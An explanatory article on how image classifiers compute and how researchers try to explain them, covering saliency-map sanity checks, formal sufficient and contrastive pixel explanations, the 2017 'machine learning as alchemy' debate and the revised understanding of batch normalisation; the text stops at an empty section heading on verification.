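# Formal analysis of how image classifiers work, as a basis for a science of deep learning

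## How an image classifier computes and what it means to explain it

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. People use classifiers to read traffic signs, screen medical scans and label photographs. Classifiers belong to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Engineers can easily measure how often a classifier gives the right label, but they usually cannot explain how it arrives at a label. Formal analysis is the attempt to explain this using exact definitions and, where possible, proofs. Some researchers hope that a full explanation of image classifiers could be the starting point for a general science of deep learning.

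### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, which the classifier processes using only arithmetic. A grey pixel has one brightness value, and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore 150,528 numbers.

The basic operation is convolution. A filter, a small block of numbers called weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. For example, a row of four pixels might have brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, dark on the left and bright on the right, and the filter might be (−1, +1). The sum is 0 over the two dark pixels, (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 over the dark pixel and its bright neighbour, and −1 + 1 = 0 over the two bright pixels. The output 0, 1, 0 marks the one place where dark turns to bright, so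 the filter detects an edge. Because the same two weights apply at every position, the filter finds the edge wherever it lies in the row.

Reversing the row to 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the output to 0, −1, 0. Most networks then pass each sum through a nonlinearity, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With the ReLU, the reversed row gives 0, 0, 0, so the unit responds only to edges that run from dark to bright. The nonlinearity also makes depth useful, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

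Practical filters cover a two-dimensional patch and all its colour channels. For filter $k$ on a patch $x'$ the sum is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{k,c,i,j}\, x'_{c,i,j},$$

where $c$ runs over channels, $i$ and $j$ over rows and columns, and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. Filters in the next layer operate on these activations and no longer on pixels, so a unit there may respond to an arrangement of edges, such as a corner. Pooling layers shrink the grids, often by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Near the end come fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. The final layer returns one raw score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits $s_1, \dots, s_C$ into probabilities: $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.

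AlexNet, a 2012 network that gave one of the earliest demonstrations of what convolution could do for object recognition, illustrates the scale of image classifiers. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes a version whose first layer applies 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and produces 64 grids of 55 by 55 activations. Four more convolutional layers, with pooling, reduce the image to 9,216 numbers, and three fully connected layers turn those into 1,000 logits. The network has around 61 million weights and biases, nearly 38 million of them in the first fully connected layer, which has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

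Vision transformers are a newer family of classifiers. They cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and use a mechanism called attention to mix information between patches, however far apart they are. Like earlier classifiers, they turn pixels into layers of activations and then into logits.

### Training and the datasets

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them on images whose correct class is already on record. For each image a loss function measures the error. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy, which for a single image reduces to $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient of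 the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all weights and biases, and $\gamma$ is the step size. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a small random batch of images.

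Training can turn the two-weight filter into an edge detector without anyone designing one. Suppose its weights start at (0.1, 0.2) and its activation is the score for "edge". When the pair (0, 1) is labelled "edge", training raises the score by increasing the right weight; changing the left weight would have no effect because it is multiplied by zero. When the pair (1, 1) is labelled "no edge", training lowers the score by decreasing both weights. Over many such pairs, the left weight becomes negative and the right weight stays positive.

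Research on explaining classifiers often uses the same few collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists test errors of 12 per cent for a plain linear classifier, 0.95 per cent for an early convolutional network and 0.23 per cent for a committee of 35 later ones. According to Krizhevsky's page for the dataset, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes. In the 2011 competition that used it, convolutional networks were more accurate than human test subjects.

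ImageNet is far larger, with more than 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, according to *Pushing the envelope in deep visual recognition for mobile platforms* (2017). Most researchers use the name to mean the thousand-category subset used in an annual recognition challenge. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reports that the 2010 version of this subset has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images. It adds that many pictures contain several of the listed objects, so even a person would struggle to get a perfect score.

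### Complete access and no explanation

Anyone with a trained classifier's file can read every weight, rerun every multiplication and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet people cannot understand how the classifier works by reading the list of weights. Fong attributes this to the number of parameters, since inspecting 61 million of them is not feasible.

A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to explain, since even the toy filter needs explaining. The weights (−1, +1) describe the filter completely, but "detects an edge from dark to bright" is a different kind of description, of how the output depends on the input, and finding it took a worked example. In a deeper layer, the same two weights would multiply the activations of other units, so they couldn't be interpreted until someone had worked out what those units respond to.

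"Explain" can also mean identifying which parts of the input mattered for a decision, describing what the network computed between the pixels and the logits, or showing why training produced that computation and not another. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, the two middle pixels mattered, the network subtracted each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and kept the positive differences, and training produced this computation because pairs with and without edges pulled the weights to opposite signs. One can have any of these answers without the others, for example by knowing that the middle pixels mattered but not that the network subtracted.

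The literature mostly separates questions about inputs from questions about inner computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of method. Behavioural methods study how outputs vary with inputs, and attributional methods trace a prediction back to individual inputs. The other two kinds examine the network's internals. Concept-based methods search the activations for ideas that people already have, while mechanistic methods try to reconstruct the computation itself in terms of features (properties of the image that the network represents internally) and circuits (the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour). *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms a human can understand. Under that definition, why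 training produced those computations is a separate question.

Explaining what training produces is also hard. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomly shuffled the labels of their training images and still trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on those images, though the networks did no better than guessing on new ones. The same architecture can therefore memorise random labels or learn to recognise digits, depending on the data it is trained on. An explanation has to include that data as well as the network and the update rule.

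### Heat maps and the randomisation tests

For years the most popular way to show which inputs mattered was the saliency map, which assigns each pixel a number for its relevance and is displayed as a heat map. The simplest version is the gradient $\partial S / \partial x$ of a class score $S$ with respect to the pixels. If the toy network takes its largest activation as the score for "edge", the gradient for the row 0, 0, 1, 1 is (0, −1, +1, 0), so the map highlights the two middle pixels. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The second pixel now gets a zero only because it is black, even though brightening it would erase the edge. Neither formula gives a user a way to determine which map is correct.

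Researchers proposed many more variants. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU. GradCAM weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Researchers often chose between these methods by how appealing the maps looked, and Adebayo and colleagues tested whether that was reliable.

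Their model parameter randomisation test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input (in 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier), and compared each new map with the original by rank correlation and two measures of image similarity. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The correlation of the signed values dropped to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, so a person looking at the map would have missed the change.

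The data randomisation test compares maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. In this test too, Guided Backpropagation assigned positive relevance across most of a handwritten digit even when the network had only memorised shuffled labels. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

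The failing maps mostly showed edges. An edge detector, which uses no network or training, produced strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues traced the effect in a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are above zero. That on-off pattern is constant in a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random. A viewer who expects a bird's outline to matter will readily take the outline in the map as the reason the network labeled the image "bird".

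*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a serious objection to these tests, which is that the choice of task can confound them. It builds new tasks from images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on these tasks, so the verdict on Guided Backpropagation is less secure than it looked in 2018. A map that does not depend on the model still cannot explain the model, as the 2021 paper accepts. But passing is weak evidence for a map, since it can change with the weights and still be wrong about them. The paper also concedes that in general nobody knows what the correct saliency map is.

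### What "formal" means

A formal explanation comes with an exact definition of correctness, so one can prove or refute it without anyone having to judge a picture. Suppose the toy network reports "edge" whenever its largest activation exceeds 0.8, and pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. Then in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 the two middle pixels suffice for the decision. With these pixels held at 0 and 1, the middle activation is 1, which exceeds the threshold whatever the values of the outer pixels. Neither pixel suffices alone, because an all-dark row has the same second pixel, an all-bright row has the same third pixel, and neither row has an edge.

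*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives the general definition of an explanation for neural networks as a set of input values, none of them redundant, that guarantees the predicted class for every allowed setting of the remaining inputs. For a network of realistic size, software proves this guarantee using neural network verification, which proves by computation that an output condition holds for every input in a stated region.

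When an absolute guarantee takes too much computation or is too strict, a certificate with a bounded error can replace it. One kind bounds a probability. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes probabilistic explanations as a generalisation of strict ones, which are the special case where the required probability is 1. If we fix only the third pixel of the toy network's input and draw the others uniformly at random, the network outputs "edge" in 22 per cent of cases, so that pixel alone is not an explanation when the required probability is 95 per cent. Another kind bounds a distance. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output across a continuous region of inputs. Provable guarantees are therefore available for what the network computed as well as for which pixels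 mattered.

An exact definition can still be a poor one. Holding all four pixels fixed trivially guarantees the decision, so the definition has to forbid redundant pixels. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* makes a similar criticism of Anchors, a method that adds inputs until the prediction is stable enough, with no guarantee on how many it will need. The range of allowed values matters just as much. If each pixel may move by only 0.05, the middle activation never falls below 0.9. The toy network then outputs "edge" with no pixel held fixed, so the empty set is a provably correct explanation.

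## The argument that deep learning advances by trial and error

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that "machine learning has become alchemy". He was accepting a test-of-time award with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, for an older paper. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi granted that alchemy had worked up to a point. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, much as machine learning researchers had built programs that recognise objects in photographs and beat human Go players. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and it took the Scientific Revolution to overturn their theories. Rahimi wanted systems that govern healthcare or influence elections to rest on verifiable knowledge.

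### From benchmark scores to unexplained failures

According to this argument, methods enter common use because they raise a score on a dataset such as ImageNet, and researchers often give no other reason for using them. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht regret that experimentation in machine learning has come to mean beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work", and they call "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

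The next step in the argument is that nobody knows why the chosen methods work. A good score doesn't show why, because practitioners fit the parts of a system to one another. They adjust a network's architecture until gradient descent, or a variant such as Adam, can train it. The networks they keep are therefore the ones that suit gradient descent, and Rahimi and Recht point out that an optimiser that lowers the training error faster can then give a worse error on new data. A good score is evidence about the combination, but it doesn't show which part is responsible for the result or whether that part would help in another network.

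If nobody knows why a system works, the argument continues, nobody can say what has gone wrong when it stops working. Rahimi's main example was gradient descent on a small linear network with two layers, where training failed to settle at a minimum. The problem had a very high condition number, which measures how much more steeply the loss rises in some directions than in others. A loss with only two weights shows why this matters:

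$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a\,w_1^2 + b\,w_2^2\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{a}{b}.$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - \gamma a$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \gamma b$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. The step size must stay below $2/a$, or $w_1$ grows without limit. At $\gamma = 1/a$, the first weight reaches its best value in one step, while the second is only multiplied by $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step, where $\kappa = a/b$ is the condition number. If $\kappa$ is 100,000, cutting $w_2$ to a tenth of its starting value takes about 230,000 steps. The loss therefore drops at first and then appears to stop far from the minimum.

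The condition number in the talk was $10^{20}$, which a colleague of the speakers thought unreasonably high. Rahimi and Recht reran the example at $10^5$ and report similar behaviour. The example is still less mysterious than the word "alchemy" suggests, because the two-weight case explains the slowness exactly. A practitioner whose deep classifier stops improving has no such formula, and the cause may be poor conditioning or something else.

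Rahimi also described a training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The addendum withdraws most of that example. The change had rounded one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, a value the method does not allow, which caused a series of divisions by zero. The correction does not affect two further cases from the public list of faults in Google's TensorFlow software, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution. The rounding bug counts against the claim that failures cannot be diagnosed, since a colleague diagnosed this one without any theory of why Adam works. It also shows how easily experts can blame an algorithm for a fault in the code when they have no firm expectation of how the algorithm should behave.

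Rahimi and Recht concluded that the field needs "simple experiments" and "simple theorems". Many listeners took this as a demand for more mathematics, but in the addendum they wrote that the most important part of rigour is better experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to explain one puzzling effect at a time. Hutson's 2018 report in *Science*, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, describes a follow-up paper in which Rahimi and his collaborators documented further cases and proposed remedies. One is the ablation study, in which researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. Another, which MindBlog (2018) quotes from the same report, is to break down a method's performance in detail, since a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Recht added that physicists often shrink a problem to a toy version they can fully explain.

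### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He directed AI research at Facebook at the time and had been a leading developer of the convolutional network. He called the comparison with alchemy insulting but objected mainly that it was wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, and so is inventing new methods and "yes, new tricks".

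History supports trial and error, since people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. LeCun adds the aeroplane, radio and the computer, and argues that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, taking up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. On this view, a working device is often what makes the theory worth having, so a field that waited for theory would get neither the device nor the theory. He wrote that blaming deep learning for its missing theory is like blaming James Watt for not being Carnot, the physicist who later analysed the steam engine.

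LeCun's second argument comes from the history of his own field. A neural network's loss function is non-convex, which means it can have many separate valleys, so nobody could guarantee that gradient descent would find a good solution. By LeCun's account, the networks worked well anyway, but the machine learning community still abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with convex losses and proofs. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Researchers could have spent those years improving image classifiers, among other things. Nobody can know what they would have achieved with the computers and datasets of the time, but there is a serious risk that a community that rewards provable methods will give up better ones.

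This argument counts against anyone who thinks engineers should use only what they understand, a view Rahimi and Recht deny holding. In the addendum, they ask for "more effort in justification, not less invention" and say that the field need not slow down. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agrees that alchemical methods are important and fix immediate problems. He describes the problem as one of teaching. Experts like LeCun have built up intuition over many experiments, but they discuss whole models at once, which looks like magic to a newcomer. Small experiments would let others share what the experts have learned.

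LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. According to Synced, he compared the situation to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and to the three-body problem in astronomy. In both cases scientists know the equations exactly but have no general closed-form solution. The comparison suits a classifier well, since its equations are also all known. But it does not address the other half of Rahimi's request, because engineers who cannot solve the flow equations can still learn a great deal from controlled wind tunnel tests.

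The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak defended searching under the street light in Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He grants that LeCun is right where the aim is practical, but argues that if the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to begin where one can see and then extend the light outwards. When teaching cryptography, he had already compared that field to alchemy before Claude Shannon, and Diffie and Hellman, gave it foundations. His defence only works if researchers go on to study less simplified cases. A result about two-layer linear networks is of little use to someone who trains image classifiers until someone checks whether it also holds for those classifiers.

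### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Rahimi singled out batch normalisation as a method that everyone uses and nobody understands. On stage he left out a sentence admitting that it "works amazingly well in practice", which the addendum restores. Other researchers later tested the accepted explanation of the method, so his charge can be checked against what they found.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method at Google. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that the unit produces for the $m$ images in a training batch, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and replaces each value with

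$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Here $\gamma$ is a learned scale, no longer the step size, and $\beta$ is a learned shift. Adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ lets the network undo the normalisation if that would lower the loss.

Suppose a unit outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 for a batch of four images. The mean is 4 and the variance is 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose an update to earlier layers doubles the unit's outputs and adds 10, giving 12, 16, 20 and 24. The normalised values stay the same, so the change does not affect the next layer. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are computed over every position in every image in the batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of the batch's statistics, so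 that its output for one image does not depend on which other images are processed with it.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit to a reduction in internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its weights during training. When the lower layers update their weights, the layer above receives inputs with a different distribution and has to readjust, which slows training. The shift can also push units into ranges where they hardly respond to changes in their input. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, an older nonlinearity, is almost flat for large positive or negative $x$, so the gradient there is close to zero and learning nearly stops. Batch normalisation should reduce both problems if it keeps the distributions steady.

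As evidence, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 100 units each, for 50,000 steps, both with and without batch normalisation. The normalised network reached a higher test accuracy. They also plotted the distribution of inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer during training, and it shifted much less in the normalised network. Normalisation therefore came with both steadier inputs and better accuracy, but no experiment in the paper tests whether the steadier inputs caused the better accuracy.

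The practical results were much stronger. Ioffe and Szegedy trained variants of Inception on ImageNet and counted the steps each needed to match the original model's best accuracy of 72.2 per cent.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
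| Batch normalisation, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the network in the third row, which also had a faster decay of the learning rate, weaker regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), better shuffling of the images and several other changes. Batch normalisation alone cut the steps by a factor of about 2.3. It also made at least part of the remaining speed-up possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent. Six normalised networks with their predictions combined reached a top-5 error of 4.8 per cent on the ImageNet test set, meaning that the correct class was missing from their five best guesses for 4.8 per cent of the images. This was lower than the estimated error of human raters.

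### Injecting the shift on purpose

For three years most researchers accepted the explanation along with the method. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a VGG network, a plain convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps with batches of 128 images. Its test accuracy was 83 per cent with batch normalisation and 80 per cent without. With data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the figures were 92 and 88 per cent.

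They then built a third network with both batch normalisation and a large internal covariate shift. They added random noise to every activation for every image, directly after each normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and they drew new values for both at every training step, so each unit's output distribution kept changing. If batch normalisation helps by keeping distributions steady, the noise should have destroyed the benefit.

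The noisy network trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and far better than the one with none, although its activations were less stable than those of either. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the plain network, it failed to train at all. This failure partly supports the old idea, since unstable inputs can evidently do harm. But batch normalisation can help without removing the instability, so steadier inputs cannot be the main reason it works.

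A defender could answer that the mean and variance of the activations are the wrong thing to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the training process. For each layer they computed the gradient $G$ at the current weights, then updated all the earlier layers and computed the gradient $G'$ for the same layer. The distance $\lVert G - G' \rVert$ measures how much the updates to the earlier layers change this layer's gradient. On this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as those without it, and often more. The difference was largest in a network of 25 linear layers trained on artificial data. The two gradients were nearly unrelated with normalisation and almost identical throughout training without it, yet the normalised network trained much better.

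Santurkar and colleagues propose a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. Where the slope changes abruptly, the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a large step, so training has to take small steps. The researchers measured how much the gradient changed in the direction of each step in the VGG network. Early in training, the change was close to a hundred times smaller with batch normalisation. This fits the Inception results, where the biggest speedups came from higher learning rates.

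They also prove part of the claim. Take two networks with identical weights, one of which has a batch normalisation layer after a given linear layer. Write $g$ for the gradient of the plain network's loss with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of $m$ images, and $\hat{g}$ for the same gradient in the normalised network. Then

$$\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle g, \hat{x}\rangle^2\right),$$

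where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\hat{x}$ is the list of normalised outputs. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would raise or lower all the outputs together, and the second is the part that would stretch them. Normalisation cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. For the batch of four images above, suppose the gradient is (3, 0, 1, 4), with a squared length of 26. The first term removes 16 and the second 0.8, so if $\gamma$ equals $\sigma$ the squared length is at most 9.2.

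If the learned scale $\gamma$ is larger than $\sigma$, the theorem's leading factor exceeds one and can cancel the reduction. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, states a similar result and describes the smoothing as considerable in certain situations, for instance when $\gamma$ is smaller than the batch's standard deviation. The theorem also compares the two networks only at a single moment and does not establish how much of the faster training comes from the smoothing. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, which applies to residual networks, where shortcut connections let a signal skip blocks of layers. Batch normalisation favours these shortcuts early in training, so a deep network at first behaves like a shallow one. Santurkar and colleagues had left residual networks out of their study because the design of these networks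 already provides several of the same benefits. The smoothing explanation is better supported than the older one, but it may not be complete for every kind of classifier.

This case supports both sides of the 2017 dispute. Batch normalisation helped people train better image classifiers from the start, and by 2018 its paper had more than 6,000 citations. If researchers had waited for a correct explanation before using it, they would have lost three years of progress, as LeCun would predict. But the wrong explanation was in the title of the original paper, and most researchers believed it for those three years, although the evidence for it was one comparison on MNIST. When someone did test it, they used a standard classifier, a small public dataset and some added noise, which is very close to what Rahimi meant by a simple experiment.

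The mistaken explanation could also have led researchers to overlook methods that work. Anyone who believed that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift would have looked for new methods that keep distributions steadier. But Santurkar and colleagues tried several other normalisation methods that make the distributions shift even more than in a plain network, and networks using them trained about as well as those using batch normalisation. In the 25-layer linear network, one of these methods did better. A correct explanation widens the search to include such methods.

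### Operational and epistemic rigour

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes up the dispute nearly nine years after the speech, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes a system's reliability from our understanding of it. Operational rigour means building systems that meet defined performance standards, through testing, monitoring and benchmarks. Epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, through proofs, testable hypotheses and controlled experiments. He adds conceptual rigour, the clear definition of terms such as "intelligence". In these terms, batch normalisation had strong operational support in 2015 but little epistemic support for the explanation of why it worked.

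Nguyen argues that in modern AI, operational rigour "substitutes for" understanding instead of growing out of it. He says this is possible in AI, and much harder elsewhere, because developers can directly optimise the number that measures a system's quality, so each evaluation helps to improve the next version. Medicine also works with partial understanding, but ethical and practical limits prevent doctors from iterating on patients in this way. The ability to optimise directly partly explains why trial and error has taken deep learning so far. It also slightly weakens LeCun's historical parallel, because the builders of steam engines had no comparable way to improve a design automatically against a score, and so had more to gain from a theory.

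The substitute is only as good as the benchmarks. Nguyen cites the finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Such a classifier will score highly on a test set in which most cows stand on grass, and a user cannot tell from the score that it relies partly on the background. Small changes in which tasks a benchmark includes can also change how it ranks methods. Results also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which researchers choose largely by search and intuition, so it is often hard to tell whether a better score reflects a better method or better tuning. These are examples of the undiagnosed failures in Rahimi's argument, and a higher score does not fix them.

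Nguyen does not think deep learning is pure alchemy. Researchers can predict how a network's final loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow over many orders of magnitude, and theories of extremely wide networks predict how the best learning rate changes with size. Fourteen researchers go further, arguing in a paper announced by Imbue that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge. Nguyen thinks the field still lacks a way to assign an observed behaviour to the right level, whether that is a single unit, a group of layers, the training process or the data. The success of larger networks has also made the search for explanations less urgent, because adding computing power improves scores more predictably than understanding the system does.

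Nguyen sees one goal, alignment, for which operational rigour cannot take the lead. Alignment is the design of AI systems that act as people intend. It concerns what a system must never do, even in situations nobody has tested, whereas a benchmark covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Nguyen concludes that understanding has to come before performance in alignment, the reverse of the order that has worked for the rest of the field. An image classifier in a car or a hospital poses a smaller version of the same problem, because its test set may lack the dangerous inputs.

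AI systems that run experiments could encourage either more trial and error or more explanation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models, which speeds up the work, though the models do not yet design their successors without people. If trials become fast and easy to run, trial and error can find more improvements, and developers have less reason to ask why each one works. People would then understand a smaller share of what they use, since an unexplained system would also be choosing the changes. But the same systems could run controlled experiments like the noise test of 2018, which took little computing power and mainly needed someone to think of it. Whether they do so depends on whether developers ask them for explanations as well as higher scores. Anthropic seems to expect understanding to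 fall behind. Scientific American quotes its view that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, partly so that alignment research can keep up.

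## Proving which pixels suffice for a decision

Rahimi and Recht asked for simple theorems as well as simple experiments. Such theorems exist for single decisions by an image classifier. Each one states that a particular set of pixels is sufficient for the decision, as the two middle pixels were in the toy edge detector. Anyone can check the toy case by hand, but checking a trained network requires software.

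### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts for image $x$, $N$ for the set of all pixels, and $A$ for the set of allowed images, in which each pixel may take any value in its own permitted range. A set of pixels $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x' \in A:\quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the values of the pixels in $S$. In words, every allowed image that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same class. The counterpart is a flipping set, a set of pixels $T$ whose change can alter the class while all the others stay as they are:

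$$\exists x' \in A:\quad x'_{N\setminus T} = x_{N\setminus T} \;\text{ and }\; f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Adding pixels to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, and the same holds for flipping sets, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which lose the property if any pixel is removed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, which answers "Why this class?", and a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation, which answers "Why not another class?".

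For example, a classifier might take four pixels, each 0 or 1, and answer "yes" when $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ is at least 2. For the image (1, 1, 0, 0), the total is 3, so the answer is "yes". If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay at 1, the total is $3 + x_3 - x_4$, which is always at least 2, so $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is sufficient. If $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_4$ at 0, the total is $2 + x_2 + x_3$, so $\{x_1, x_4\}$ is sufficient too. Fixing $x_1$ alone, or only $x_1$ and $x_3$, is not enough, because the total drops to 1 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0 and $x_4$ is 1. Every sufficient set must include $x_1$, because changing it to 0 and leaving the other pixels unchanged also lowers the total to 1. These two pairs are the only minimal sufficient sets.

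That last change also makes $\{x_1\}$ a flipping set. The only other minimal one is $\{x_2, x_4\}$. Switching $x_2$ off or $x_4$ on alone lowers the total to 2, which is still a "yes", but doing both lowers it to 1, which is a "no".

The decision has two correct explanations of the same size, and the definition gives no basis for preferring either. Someone auditing the classifier who sees only the sufficient set $\{x_1, x_4\}$ might conclude that $x_2$ played no part, but $x_2$ belongs to the other explanation and is part of a change that flips the class.

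The sufficient sets and the flipping sets determine each other. If a sufficient set shared no pixel with some flipping set, that flipping set would lie entirely among the free pixels and could change the class, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, if $S$ shares a pixel with every flipping set, the free pixels contain no flipping set, so changing them cannot alter the class and $S$ is sufficient. A hitting set of a family is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the family. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$ must contain $x_1$ and either $x_2$ or $x_4$, which gives the two pairs found above. Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from a 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems. It applies to any classifier that can be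 expressed in logic.

It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a pixel belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. Pixel $x_3$ belongs to neither, so it is irrelevant to this decision, although the classifier gives it the same weight as $x_2$. The relation also helps with computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting flipping sets and then computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

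### How verification settles the question

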